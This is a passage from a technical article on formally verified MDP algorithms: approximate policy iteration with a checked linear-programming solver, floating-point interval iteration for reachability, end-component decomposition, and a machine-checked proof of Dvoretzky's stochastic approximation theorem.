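(1 - l) * pol_err (dec_list_to_pol p) ≤ 2 * l * err
```

Here `l` is the discount factor, `p` is the returned decision list, and `err` is the Bellman error of the returned weights. `pol_err` is the amount by which the policy's true value falls short of $V^*$ in the worst state. The theorem assumes that the weights repeated in the last round.

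Write $v$ for the weighted sum, $\beta$ for its Bellman error and $\pi$ for the greedy policy. The bound that certifies a solver's values for table-based MDPs puts $V^*$ within $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ of $v$. It applies to $V_\pi$ as well, because $T_\pi v = T_* v$. Hence

$$\|V^* - V_\pi\| \le \|T_* V^* - T_* v\| + \|T_\pi v - T_\pi V_\pi\| \le \frac{2\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

This derivation does not assume that the weights repeat, so the bound also holds for runs that end for another reason, although the theorem above does not cover them. When the weights repeat, the minimum $\varphi$ of the linear program equals the Bellman error.

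The theorem printed in the body of the paper has the weighted sum $v$ in place of the policy's values $V_\pi$. That version is false for some small discount factors. At $\gamma = 0$ its right-hand side is zero, so it would imply that $v$ equals $V^*$ even if the basis functions cannot express the rewards. The Isabelle theorem uses $V_\pi$ and so bounds the policy's loss, as Guestrin and colleagues did.

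For the ring, the bound is $18 \cdot 0.288 \approx 5.19$, but the actual loss is zero because the policy happens to be optimal. In the two-state example, if the only basis function is the constant 1, both states always have the same estimated value. "Go" then appears to bring no future benefit, so the greedy policy stays in A. The algorithm converges to a weight of 15 with a Bellman error of 0.5. The resulting policy is suboptimal and loses 6.36 in state A, which is within the theorem's bound of 9.

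The theorem also does not guarantee that the weights will ever repeat from one iteration to the next. The algorithm can cycle between policies, although it converged in all of Guestrin and colleagues' experiments. There is also no useful bound on the error before the run. Setting all weights to zero gives an error no larger than the largest reward, so the fitted error cannot exceed the largest reward either. For the ring, this guarantees only that the loss is at most 54, which is not useful because no policy can earn more than 30. A user can tell whether the basis functions were good enough only from the error at the end of the run.

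### Checking a linear-programming answer

Fast solvers for linear programs are large pieces of software, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz did not verify one. Their program accepts an answer only together with a proof that it is optimal. The two-state example with a constant basis function has a linear program with just two variables, $w$ and $\varphi$. For the policy "stay", with rewards 1 and 2, the task is to minimize $\varphi$ subject to

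$$\varphi \ge 0.1w - 1, \qquad \varphi \ge 1 - 0.1w, \qquad \varphi \ge 0.1w - 2, \qquad \varphi \ge 2 - 0.1w.$$

Suppose the solver returns $w = 15$ and $\varphi = 0.5$. Substitution confirms that all four constraints hold. Adding half of the first constraint to half of the last cancels the terms with $w$ and leaves $\varphi \ge 0.5$. The multipliers ½, 0, 0, ½ are therefore the certificate that no choice of $w$ allows a smaller $\varphi$.

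In general, such multipliers solve a second linear program, called the dual. The checker tests that they are non-negative, that the weighted constraints add up to a bound on the objective, and that this bound equals the solver's value. By the strong duality theorem, suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear program has an optimal solution, so a correct solver can supply them. A faulty solver might return $w = 20$ and $\varphi = 1$, which also satisfies the constraints. But no valid multipliers exist to prove $\varphi \ge 1$, so the checker rejects the answer.

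The check uses exact fractions, so the solver has to return exact fractions too. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz use SoPlex, which was more reliable on large problems than QSopt_ex, the other solver they tried. The checker never reduces fractions to lowest terms, because doing so after every operation took a lot of computation. The one remaining assumption about the solver is that it always gives the same answer to the same problem, as SoPlex does, because the verified code treats it as a mathematical function. The checker isn't specific to MDPs, so other verification projects can reuse it.

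### Changes to the published algorithm

Formalization revealed a mistake in the construction of decision lists. Guestrin and colleagues compute the scope of a bonus from the variables that matter under the chosen action, but omit those that matter under the default. For example, a computer works after a restart whatever its earlier status, so the scope computed from the restart alone might be empty. The bonus still depends on whether the computer and its predecessor were working, because those variables matter under the default. The problem doesn't appear in the original ring example because the same dependencies are listed there for every action. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz add the missing variables.

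Two other changes concern the linear program. The original construction can produce constraints that set a variable to $-\infty$, which the solvers do not accept. The verified version omits these constraints, and a proof shows that this leaves the possible weights unchanged. The construction also creates extra variables for each decision-list entry, and Guestrin and colleagues do not discuss how to keep their names distinct. If two entries shared a variable, the combined constraints could exclude valid weights, so the verified version labels each variable with its entry.

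The whole development has about 20,000 lines, two thirds of them for turning the abstract algorithm into efficient Scala code.

### Running times

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz tested the program on ring networks and on star networks, in which the computers connect to a central machine. They ran it on a laptop processor with a discount factor of 0.9, and the weights repeated after at most five rounds.

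| Computers | Constraints, ring | Total time, ring | Solver time, ring | Total time, star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,378 | 1.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| 11 | 25,258 | 12.4 s | 3.4 s | 1.5 s |
| 15 | 48,778 | 34.7 s | 8.7 s | 2.3 s |
| 19 | 79,978 | 92.2 s | 30.3 s | 3.7 s |

A ring of 19 computers has about half a million states. Beyond that size, SoPlex failed to find an exact solution, and the preprint's longer table has no running time for 18 computers either. The star scaled much further, to $2^{40}$ states in 45 seconds. Schäffeler compares this size, about $10^{12}$, with the $10^5$ states that the verified table-based programs can handle. The comparison is fair for the star, but the gain is small on the ring. Guestrin and colleagues had reported results for unverified code on problems with more than $10^{40}$ states.

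The published results include times and problem sizes but not the Bellman errors, so readers cannot tell how good the policies were. To handle larger systems, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz suggest using a floating-point solver and certifying a bound on its error. The bound on the policy's loss would then have to include that error bound.

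## Reachability without discounting, in floating-point arithmetic

The verified planning programs keep their guarantees only with exact fractions, and all except backward induction need a discount factor below 1. Many safety questions have no sensible discount factor. An engineer who asks whether a router's queue will ever overflow cares as much about an overflow after a million steps as about one after ten. Probabilistic model checkers compute the probability that such an event ever happens in a mathematical model of the system, often an MDP, and they use floating-point numbers for speed. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) verifies a program of this kind and proves that it outputs an interval that contains the model's true probability despite rounding.

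### A small change can hide a large error

To find the probability of ever reaching certain states, we merge them into a single goal that the process never leaves. A second state, the dead end, stands for all states from which the goal is out of reach. The largest probability that any policy can achieve is a fixed point of

$$(F_{\max}\, v)(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $v$ is always 1 at the goal and 0 at the dead end. The operator $F_{\min}$ for the smallest probability takes the minimum instead. If the goal is a failure, the maximum is the worst case over all policies.

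Without $\gamma$, the earlier contraction proof gives only a factor of 1, so distances cannot grow but need not shrink. Banach's theorem no longer applies, and the stopping rule for discounted problems would divide by zero. Value iteration from zero still converges to the right answer, because the guess after $n$ rounds is the best probability of reaching the goal within $n$ steps, but it is hard to know when to stop. Model checkers used to stop when a round changed the values by less than some threshold.

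Suppose a state loops back to itself with probability 0.999 and moves to the goal or to the dead end with probability 0.0005 each. The two exits are equally likely, so the true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. Value iteration from zero gives 0.0005 after one round. If the threshold is 0.001, this change is below it, so the program stops and returns 0.0005.

After $n$ rounds the guess is $0.5\,(1-0.999^n)$, and its error is 999 times the last change. A smaller threshold would help here, but for any threshold, a slow enough loop would still make the iteration stop too early. Testing the relative change with the same threshold also stops too early, after 694 rounds, at about 0.25 instead of 0.5.

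*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) reports that the model checker PRISM made this mistake on a chain of 21 states with the goal at one end and a dead end at the other. From the middle, the process moves either way with equal probability. From any other inner state, it moves one step closer to the nearer end or jumps back to the middle, again with equal probability. The true probability of reaching the goal from the middle is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM returned 0.000977 after 10 rounds. When it tested the relative change instead, it returned 0.198 after 780 rounds. It reported convergence and gave no warning. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* describes a similar failure on an MDP with 41 states, where the correct answer is again 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.194, and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0.

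### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, with one sequence rising from 0 everywhere except at the goal and the other falling from 1 everywhere except at the dead end. Both apply the same order-preserving operator $F$. If $u$ is at least the true probability $P$ in every state, then $F u \ge F P = P$, so the next iterate is also an upper bound. The same argument works for the lower bound. The true value therefore lies between the two sequences, and the program can stop when the gap between them is at most $\varepsilon$.

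In the loop example the bounds after $n$ rounds are $0.5\,(1 \pm 0.999^n)$.

| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.3162 | 0.6838 | 0.368 | 0.00018 |
| 3,000 | 0.4751 | 0.5249 | 0.050 | 0.000025 |
| 5,000 | 0.4966 | 0.5034 | 0.0067 | 0.0000034 |
| 6,905 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 | 0.0010 | 0.0000005 |

The gap is the probability that the process is still in the loop after $n$ steps. On the chain that misled PRISM, Haddad and Monmege's prototype also ended with the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005, after 10,548 rounds. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), two groups independently discovered this stopping rule about a decade ago, and model checkers later adopted it.

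### Why end components stop the upper sequence

Now add an action "pause" that keeps the process in the loop state with certainty. Pausing never helps to reach the goal, so the maximum probability is still 0.5. But the upper sequence now stays at 1 forever, because it starts at 1 and pausing gives a score of 1 again. Every number from 0.5 to 1 is now a fixed point of $F_{\max}$ at this state. With a discount factor, each pause would multiply the guess by $\gamma$, and the overestimate would shrink to zero.

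The loop state with the action "pause" is an end component, a set of states together with some of their actions such that

- these actions never lead out of the set, and
- they allow the process to get from every state in the set to every other.

A policy can therefore stay in an end component forever. The original loop is not an end component, because repeating its only action eventually leads out of the loop with probability 1.

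Collapsing the end components fixes the problem. From any state in an end component, a policy can reach every other state in it with probability 1, so all its states have the same maximum probability of reaching the goal and can be merged into one. The merged state keeps only the actions that might leave the component. In the example, this deletes "pause", and the upper sequence falls to 0.5 as before. An end component with no way out becomes part of the dead end, unless it is the goal itself.

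Minimum probabilities need a different reduction. The minimum in the example is 0, since a policy can pause forever, but the upper sequence of $F_{\min}$ falls only to 0.5. Every end component other than the goal has minimum probability 0, so the reduction can merge all of them into the dead end.

Before iterating, model checkers usually merge the states whose probability is 0 or 1. Haddad and Monmege point out that this is enough for minimum probabilities but not for maximum ones. The loop state with "pause" has a maximum probability of 0.5, so the usual merging would leave it unchanged.

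### The convergence proof

After the reduction, the process can stay forever only in the goal or the dead end. To bound the speed of convergence, Haddad and Monmege sort the states into levels. Level 0 contains the goal and the dead end, and each higher level contains the remaining states where every action has some chance of leading to a lower level. No state is left over, because a set of leftover states would contain another end component. Let $I$ be the highest level and $\eta$ the smallest positive transition probability. Under any policy, the process reaches the goal or the dead end within $I$ steps with probability at least $\eta^I$. The probability that it has reached neither after $nI$ steps is therefore at most $(1-\eta^I)^n$.

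This also bounds the gap. For minimum probabilities, let $\sigma$ be a policy that minimizes the chance of reaching the goal within $k$ steps. That chance is the lower bound after $k$ rounds. The upper bound is the smallest chance, over all policies, of avoiding the dead end for $k$ steps, so it is at most the chance of avoiding it under $\sigma$. The gap is therefore at most the chance of reaching neither state within $k$ steps under $\sigma$.

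The resulting limit on the number of rounds is often much higher than necessary. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit is 13,813 rounds for the simple loop, which needs 6,905, and 70,710 for the chain, which needs 10,548. Measuring the gap during the run is therefore better than fixing the number of rounds in advance.

Kohlen and colleagues prove this convergence theorem in Isabelle, building on Hölzl's library for MDPs, and also prove that both reductions preserve the relevant probabilities. For the minimum reachability probability, Haddad and Monmege had matched policies of the original MDP with policies of the reduced one, but gave few details for one direction. Kohlen and colleagues instead show that the minimum probability of reaching the goal within $n$ steps is the same in both MDPs for every $n$, and then take the limit.

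The paper's printed convergence proof contains a mistake. It treats the minimum probability of reaching either the goal or the dead end as the sum of the two separate minimums. If one action leads to the goal and another to the dead end, both minimums are 0, but the process reaches one of the two states with probability 1. The theorem is still correct, and Haddad and Monmege's argument with a single policy $\sigma$ avoids the mistake.

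### Rounding down and rounding up

Processors can be set to round each floating-point result up or down. The verified program rounds every operation on the lower sequence down and every operation on the upper sequence up. Kohlen and colleagues can therefore prove the algorithm correct for real numbers and then, without estimating the size of any rounding error, replace each real number with a floating-point number known to be no larger in the lower sequence and no smaller in the upper one.

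Each operation needs its own proof that it preserves this relation. Multiplication doesn't preserve it for negative numbers, since −2 is a lower bound for 1 but (−2) · (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 · 1. The framework therefore allows only non-negative numbers, which is enough for probabilities. Taking a minimum preserves the relation even if rounding changes which number is smaller. For example, if 5 and 6 have lower bounds 4 and 3, the program picks 3, which comes from 6 but is still a lower bound for the true minimum, 5.

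The conclusion about the program for minimum probabilities contains the line

```
∀s ∈ states M. lb s ≤ P_inf M s ∧ P_inf M s ≤ ub s
```

Here `P_inf M s` is the minimum probability of reaching the goal from `s` in the MDP `M`. The numbers `lb` and `ub` are real, and the program returns one floating-point number that is at most `lb` and another that is at least `ub`. The theorem holds whenever the program stops, because the bounds are valid after every round. A fault in the stopping test could make the interval too wide, but the interval would still contain `P_inf M s`.

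The theorem does not guarantee that the floating-point interval becomes narrow. When an iteration would lower the upper bound by less than the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers, rounding up returns the old value and the sequence stalls. In the loop example this happens roughly $10^{-13}$ from 0.5, which is harmless. If the process left the loop with a total probability of only $10^{-12}$ per step, the sequence would stall about $10^{-4}$ from 0.5. The program would then run until it reached its iteration limit and return a wide but correct interval.

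### From Isabelle to a model checker

Kohlen and colleagues produce code for LLVM, an intermediate language that compilers for C and Rust also use. They again use refinement, this time down to arrays of 64-bit floating-point numbers and 64-bit integers. The sepref tool generates the LLVM program and a proof that it matches the previous version. The program updates values in place, as in Gauss-Seidel value iteration.

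The arrays have the same layout as in mcsta, an existing model checker from the Modest Toolset, so the verified code can replace mcsta's own interval iteration without slow conversions. The rest of mcsta still has to supply a well-formed, reduced MDP. A small piece of unverified code converts mcsta's probabilities, which are fractions of 64-bit integers, into lower and upper floating-point bounds. It first converts the numerator and denominator to floating point, then divides them twice, once rounding down and once rounding up. Not every integer above $2^{53}$ has an exact floating-point form, so the first step could round a larger numerator or denominator and make the bounds wrong.

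Kohlen and colleagues compared the verified program with two unverified versions of interval iteration in mcsta, one in C# with ordinary rounding and one in C with directed rounding. They used 49 problems from the standard Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, each with between $10^6$ and $10^8$ states, and set $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. The verified program took about as long as the other two. It reached the required precision on every problem within the ten-minute limit, so stalling was not a problem in practice. The verified program and the unverified C version both used on average 20% more memory than the C# version. The times cover only the iteration, not the construction and reduction of the MDP.

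In the planning-competition tests, by contrast, the verified programs needed slow exact arithmetic to keep their guarantee.

### Finding the end components

The reduction needs the maximal end components, those that are not part of a larger one. In *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs*, Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich (2025) verify an algorithm that finds them. It depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

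The algorithm starts from strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of states that can all reach one another. Such a set need not be an end component, because its actions may also lead outside. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the strongly connected components of the remaining states.
2. Record every component that no remaining action can leave as a maximal end component, and remove it.
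3. Delete all actions that might lead from one component to another.

Hartmanns and colleagues illustrate this with four states. State 0 has one action that leads to state 2 and another that leads to 0 or 1. State 1 leads to 0, state 2 leads to 1 or 3, and state 3 leads only to itself. In the first round, the components are {0, 1, 2} and {3}. The algorithm records {3} and deletes state 2's action, which might lead there. State 2 now has no actions and forms a trivial component of its own. In the second round, the algorithm records this component and deletes the action from 0 to 2. In the third round, it records {0, 1}, where a policy can stay forever. The algorithm always terminates because every round finds at least one component without an exit.

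The code for the first step builds on earlier work by the same researchers, *Fast Verified SCCs for Probabilistic Model Checking*. They had to change its data structures because the graph now shrinks from round to round.

They tested the LLVM program on 61 problems, aiming for sizes between 500,000 and 100 million states. The standard benchmark set rarely contains non-trivial end components, so they added problems that do. The verified program was slightly slower than mcsta's C# code and about as fast as a C++ version that they had optimized by hand. The C# code had the higher peak memory on 42 problems and used 8.2% more on average. The C# code also crashed on one problem that the verified program solved using almost 31 of the laptop's 32 GB.

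After the end components are found, mcsta still has to collapse them to complete the reduction, and neither of the two verified programs does that. Kohlen's *Artifact to the paper "A Fast and Verified Probabilistic Model Checking Pipeline"* (2025) adds a verified reduction for minimum probabilities.

### Checking the answer instead

As with linear programs, one could leave the solver unverified and check its answer. A natural test applies the operator once and confirms that the lower bound does not fall and the upper bound does not rise. Passing the test shows that some fixed point lies between the bounds, but it may be the wrong one. In the loop example with "pause", the interval from 0.9 to 1 passes the test for the maximum probability, although the true value is 0.5. Kohlen and colleagues therefore note that such a checker would also need a certificate that the MDP is reduced.

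*Fixed point certificates for reachability and expected rewards in MDPs* (2025) presents certificates that work for every finite MDP, reduced or not, with a soundness proof and a verified checker in Isabelle. The model checker Storm can now produce these certificates, and the researchers used them to formally certify the reference results in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set for the first time.

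## Stochastic approximation: Dvoretzky's theorem in Coq and Isabelle

All the algorithms so far take the transition probabilities as input. Convergence proofs for learning agents, which only have samples, often rely on a general theorem about noisy iterations, such as Aryeh Dvoretzky's. Vajjha and colleagues proved Dvoretzky's theorem in Coq, and as far as they know, theirs is the first machine-checked proof of any theorem in stochastic approximation. The hypotheses of Chevallier's Isabelle version, as printed in the thesis, rule out all noise.

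### From averages to noisy equations

Suppose an agent wants to estimate the value of "go" in state A of the two-state example. As before, the rest of its table is already correct, so each target is 18 or 14.73, but now someone puts the agent back in A after every attempt. The natural estimate is the average of the targets $y_0, y_1, \dots$ seen so far. The agent can update it without storing old targets:

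$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\,(y_n - x_n), \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

If the first four targets are 18, 18, 14.73 and 18, the estimates are 18, 18, 16.91 and 17.18. By the strong law of large numbers, they converge almost surely to the true mean, 16.36.

The general scheme replaces $1/(n+1)$ by a step size $a_n$ and the difference $y_n - x_n$ by some function of the sample and the current estimate:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n f(y_n, x_n).$$

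Stochastic approximation is a way to search for an $x$ at which $f(Y,x)$ is zero on average. Vajjha's thesis, *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022), uses an example from a textbook by Kushner and Yin, in which an experimenter wants the dose at which a drug works with a given probability, say 0.8. Testing one dose on many patients before trying the next would waste most of the tests on doses far from the right one. In 1951, Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed adjusting the dose after every observation. With $f = 0.8 - y$, where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and step size $a_n$, a success lowers the dose by $0.2\,a_n$ and a failure raises it by $0.8\,a_n$. At the right dose, the two effects cancel on average.

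The thesis also includes a small simulation. The task is to find where the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ equals one half, which is at $x = 0$. The observations have noise with standard deviation 1, as large as the function's whole range. With steps of $n^{-0.8}$, all 30 runs were close to 0 after 4,000 updates.

### What the step sizes have to do

The Robbins-Monro condition requires positive step sizes with

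$$\sum_n a_n = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_n a_n^2 < \infty.$$

The first part prevents the estimate from stopping short of the target. Suppose the steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite, and there is no noise, so every target is 16.36. Each update multiplies the remaining error by $1 - a_n$, and the product of these factors tends to 1/2. An estimate that starts at 0 therefore never exceeds 8.18.

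The second part controls the noise. With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate in the example keeps fluctuating around 16.36 with a standard deviation of about 0.38, however long the agent continues. The estimate can also fail to converge when the steps shrink to zero. Let $a_n = 1/\sqrt n$, and let the noise at step $n$ be $\sqrt n$ or $-\sqrt n$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and otherwise 0. The noise always has variance 1. The update multiplies it by $a_n$, so the estimate jumps by 1 in either direction with total probability $1/n$. The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so if the noise terms are independent, the jumps almost surely never stop.

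Vajjha and colleagues say the second part protects against correlated noise terms. The example shows that it matters for independent noise too, but it is not always necessary. When the noise is bounded, as in the two-state example, the running estimate also converges with steps of $1/\sqrt n$, and schedules whose steps shrink more slowly can converge faster in practice. Zhang notes that proofs for such schedules need a more recent method.

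Dvoretzky (1956), in *On Stochastic Approximation*, also found the best step sizes for the special case of estimating a mean. If the noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$ and the starting error is at most $C$, the step sizes $C^2/(\sigma^2 + nC^2)$ give the smallest guaranteed mean squared error. As $C$ grows, they approach $1/n$, the step sizes of the running average.

### Noise that averages to zero given the past

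The strong law covers independent samples, but a learning agent's samples depend on what it has learned so far. Suppose the agent doesn't know the value of A and uses its estimate $x$ instead. Its target is then 18 or $0.9x$, with mean $9 + 0.45x$, and the noise is $\pm(9 - 0.45x)$. This is $\pm 9$ when $x = 0$ and about $\pm 1.64$ when $x = 16.36$. The size of the noise depends on earlier samples, but the noise still has mean zero given those samples.

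To state this formally, let $\mathcal F_n$ be the collection of events whose occurrence is settled by the time the algorithm has computed its $n$-th estimate. This collection must be a σ-algebra, meaning that it contains the certain event and is closed under complements and countable unions. Events that are settled stay settled, so $\mathcal F_1 \subseteq \mathcal F_2 \subseteq \dots$. Such an increasing sequence of σ-algebras is called a filtration. A random variable is $\mathcal F_n$-measurable if the events in $\mathcal F_n$ determine its value.

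The conditional expectation $\mathbb E[Z \mid \mathcal F_n]$ is the expected value of $Z$ given everything settled by step $n$. It is itself a random variable, because it depends on what has happened. Take the return of an agent that starts in A and always chooses "go". Before the first attempt its expected value is 16.36. After the first attempt, the conditional expectation is 18 if the attempt succeeded and 14.73 if it failed. Formally, $\mathbb E[Z \mid \mathcal F_n]$ is an $\mathcal F_n$-measurable random variable with

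$$\mathbb E\big[\,\mathbb E[Z \mid \mathcal F_n]\;\mathbf 1_A\big] = \mathbb E[Z\,\mathbf 1_A] \quad\text{for every } A \in \mathcal F_n,$$

where $\mathbf 1_A$ is 1 if $A$ occurs and 0 otherwise. This determines it up to an event of probability 0.

The assumption on the noise $W_n$ between estimates $n$ and $n+1$ is now

$$W_n \text{ is } \mathcal F_{n+1}\text{-measurable} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E[W_n \mid \mathcal F_n] = 0.$$

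This kind of noise is called martingale-difference noise because its running total is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. The two indices differ because the noise is still unknown at step $n$ and becomes known one step later.

### Dvoretzky's theorem

Dvoretzky's idea was to treat a noisy algorithm as a convergent deterministic one with noise added on top. Let $X_n$ be real-valued and $\mathcal F_n$-measurable, and let

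$$X_{n+1} = T_n(X_1, \dots, X_n) + W_n,$$

where each $T_n$ is a measurable function from $\mathbb R^n$ to $\mathbb R$ and $W_n$ is martingale-difference noise with $\sum_n \mathbb E[W_n^2] < \infty$. Suppose there are a target $x_*$ and non-negative numbers $\alpha_n, \beta_n, \gamma_n$ with

$$\alpha_n \to 0, \qquad \sum_n \beta_n < \infty, \qquad \sum_n \gamma_n = \infty,$$

such that for all real $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

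$$|T_n(x_1,\dots,x_n) - x_*| \le \max\big(\alpha_n,\; (1+\beta_n)\,|x_n - x_*| - \gamma_n\big).$$

Then $X_n$ converges to $x_*$ almost surely.

The last inequality means that the deterministic part either lands within $\alpha_n$ of the target or brings the estimate closer by $\gamma_n$, apart from a small relative error $\beta_n$. The table shows what can go wrong when only one hypothesis fails, with the target always 0.

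| Missing hypothesis | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Noise has mean zero given the past | $T_n$ moves the estimate closer by $1/n$ and the "noise" always adds $1/n$ back, so the estimate stays at 1 |
| $\sum_n \mathbb E[W_n^2] < \infty$ | $T_n$ always returns 0, but a coin toss then adds 1 or −1 |
| $\alpha_n \to 0$ | $T_n$ always returns 1 |
| $\sum_n \beta_n < \infty$ | With $\beta_n = \gamma_n = 1/n$ and no noise, the estimates can be 2, 3, 4, 5, … |
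| $\sum_n \gamma_n = \infty$ | $T_n$ returns the last estimate unchanged |

Dvoretzky gives a counterexample showing that the inequality cannot be replaced by the simpler condition that the algorithm converges when there is no noise. Let $v_n = 1/(n^2+1)$ and $s_n = v_1 + \dots + v_n$, with $s_0 = 0$. The function $T_n$ returns $s_{n-1}$ if the last estimate equals $s_{n-1}$, and otherwise returns 0. Without noise, every sequence reaches 0 within two steps and stays there. Let the noise at step $n$ be $v_n$ with probability $1 - v_n$ and $-(1-v_n)$ with probability $v_n$. Its mean is zero and its variances have a finite sum. But the noise is positive at every step with probability about 0.27, and the estimates starting from 0 are then $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$, which converge to about 1.08. At these points $T_n$ returns the estimate unchanged instead of moving it towards 0, which the inequality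 rules out.

Dvoretzky's original theorem also assumes that $X_1$ has a finite second moment, and it concludes that the mean squared error goes to zero as well. The Coq version drops this assumption and the mean-square conclusion but keeps almost sure convergence. It gives no convergence rate, although *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (Neri, Pischke and Powell, 2025) derives a version with explicit rates on paper.

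### The Robbins-Monro method as a special case

Vajjha and colleagues chose Dvoretzky's theorem because many other results follow from it. For the Robbins-Monro method, move the target and the desired value to 0, so that the update becomes $X_{n+1} = X_n - a_n Y_n$. Let $M(x)$ be the mean observation at $x$. Suppose that $M$ is non-decreasing with $M(0) = 0$ and a positive slope there, that the observations have variance at most $\sigma^2$, and that $|M(x)| \le A|x| + B$ for some constants $A$ and $B$. Separating the mean from the noise gives

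$$T_n(x) = x - a_n M(x), \qquad W_n = a_n\,(M(X_n) - Y_n).$$

The sum of the noise variances is at most $\sigma^2 \sum_n a_n^2$. This is where the proof needs the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum.

The other half of the condition supplies the pull. Since $\sum_n a_n$ is infinite, there are positive numbers $\rho_n$ that tend to 0 so slowly that $\sum_n a_n\rho_n$ is still infinite. For $a_n = 1/n$, one can take $\rho_n = 1/\log n$ from $n = 2$ on. Because $M$ has a positive slope at 0, there are also distances $\eta_n \to 0$ such that $|M(x)| \ge \rho_n$ whenever $|x| \ge \eta_n$. Now consider one step from $x$, with $n$ large enough that $a_n A \le 1$:

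- If the step doesn't cross 0 and $|x| \ge \eta_n$, the distance to 0 falls by at least $a_n\rho_n$.
- If it doesn't cross 0 and $|x| < \eta_n$, the new distance is also below $\eta_n$.
- If it crosses 0, the new distance is $a_n|M(x)| - |x| \le a_n(A|x| + B) - |x| \le a_n B$.

Dvoretzky's inequality therefore holds with $\alpha_n = \max(\eta_n, a_nB)$, $\beta_n = 0$ and $\gamma_n = a_n\rho_n$.

The third case uses the limit on the growth of $M$. Without it, the estimates can overshoot the target by more each time. Dvoretzky's example is $M(x) = x|x|$ with step sizes $1/n$ and no noise, where the estimates starting from 3 are −6, 12, −36, 288 and so on. He adds that this restriction is harmless in practice, because an experimenter usually knows some interval that contains the target and can cut off the observations outside it.

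The derivation is shorter for the running average because $T_n$ only multiplies the error by $1 - a_n$. Vajjha and colleagues proved a corollary in Coq for this situation, with the bound $\max(\alpha_n, (1+\beta_n-\gamma_n)|x_n - x_*|)$. The corollary is weaker than the main theorem, but here one can set $\gamma_n = a_n$ without having to find $\rho_n$ and $\eta_n$.

### The Derman-Sacks proof

Dvoretzky's own proof takes about five pages. Cyrus Derman and Jerome Sacks published a much shorter one in 1959, and both formalizations follow it. As before, let the target be 0.

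**Enlarging $\alpha_n$.** The proof requires $\alpha_n$ to be large enough relative to the noise that $\sum_n \mathbb E[W_n^2]/\alpha_n^2$ is finite. $\alpha_n$ can be replaced by any larger sequence that still tends to 0. A suitable sequence exists by a theorem of Paul du Bois-Reymond, which states that for every convergent series of non-negative terms, there are multipliers that tend to infinity and leave the series convergent.

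One proof uses the tail sums $r_n = \sum_{k \ge n} \mathbb E[W_k^2]$. Since $\mathbb E[W_n^2] = r_n - r_{n+1}$,

$$\frac{\mathbb E[W_n^2]}{\sqrt{r_n}} \le 2\big(\sqrt{r_n} - \sqrt{r_{n+1}}\big),$$

and the right-hand sides add up to at most $2\sqrt{r_1}$. So it is enough to make $\alpha_n$ at least $r_n^{1/4}$. The square root matters. Oliva (2024), in *Quantitative Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Methods*, divides by $r_n$ itself, which fails for the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, because every quotient is then 1/2. A formal proof must also deal with noise that eventually stops, since $r_n$ is then 0 and one cannot divide by it. The Coq proof handles such series by a separate case.

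**Summing the noise.** Let $Z_n = W_n \operatorname{sgn}(T_n)$, where the sign is 1, 0 or −1. A positive $Z_n$ pushes the estimate away from 0 and a negative one pushes it towards 0. The sign of $T_n$ is settled at step $n$, because $T_n$ is a measurable function of the estimates so far. Hence $Z_n$ also has mean zero given the past. For $i < j$ it follows that

$$\mathbb E[Z_i Z_j] = \mathbb E\big[Z_i\,\mathbb E[Z_j \mid \mathcal F_j]\big] = 0,$$

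so the variance of a sum of these terms is the sum of their variances. Kolmogorov's inequality then bounds the largest partial sum:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{m \le k \le n} \Big|\sum_{j=m}^{k} Z_j\Big| \ge \varepsilon\Big) \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{j=m}^{n}\mathbb E[Z_j^2].$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $m$ grows, so the series $\sum_n Z_n$ converges almost surely.

**Bounding single terms.** By Chebyshev's inequality, $|Z_n|$ exceeds $\alpha_n$ with probability at most $\mathbb E[W_n^2]/\alpha_n^2$. The enlarged $\alpha_n$ makes the sum of these probabilities finite. The Borel-Cantelli lemma then implies that, almost surely, $|Z_n|$ exceeds $\alpha_n$ only finitely many times, so $|Z_n| \le \alpha_n$ from some step on.

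After that step there are two possibilities. If $|T_n| \le \alpha_n$, then $|X_{n+1}| \le 2\alpha_n$. If $|T_n| > \alpha_n$, the noise is too small to change the sign, so $|X_{n+1}| = |T_n| + Z_n$, and Dvoretzky's inequality applies to $|T_n|$. Together,

$$|X_{n+1}| \le \max\big(2\alpha_n,\; (1+\beta_n)|X_n| + Z_n - \gamma_n\big).$$

**A lemma without probability.** For almost every run, this is now a statement about ordinary sequences of real numbers. First suppose that all $\beta_n$ are 0. If the second term were the larger one at every step from $N$ on, then $|X_{n+1}|$ would be at most $|X_N|$ plus a convergent sum of $Z_j$ minus a divergent sum of $\gamma_j$. It would eventually be negative, which is impossible. So there are arbitrarily late steps $k$ with $|X_{k+1}| \le 2\alpha_k$. Counting from the last such step before $n$,

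$$|X_{n+1}| \le 2\alpha_k + \Big|\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} Z_j\Big|,$$

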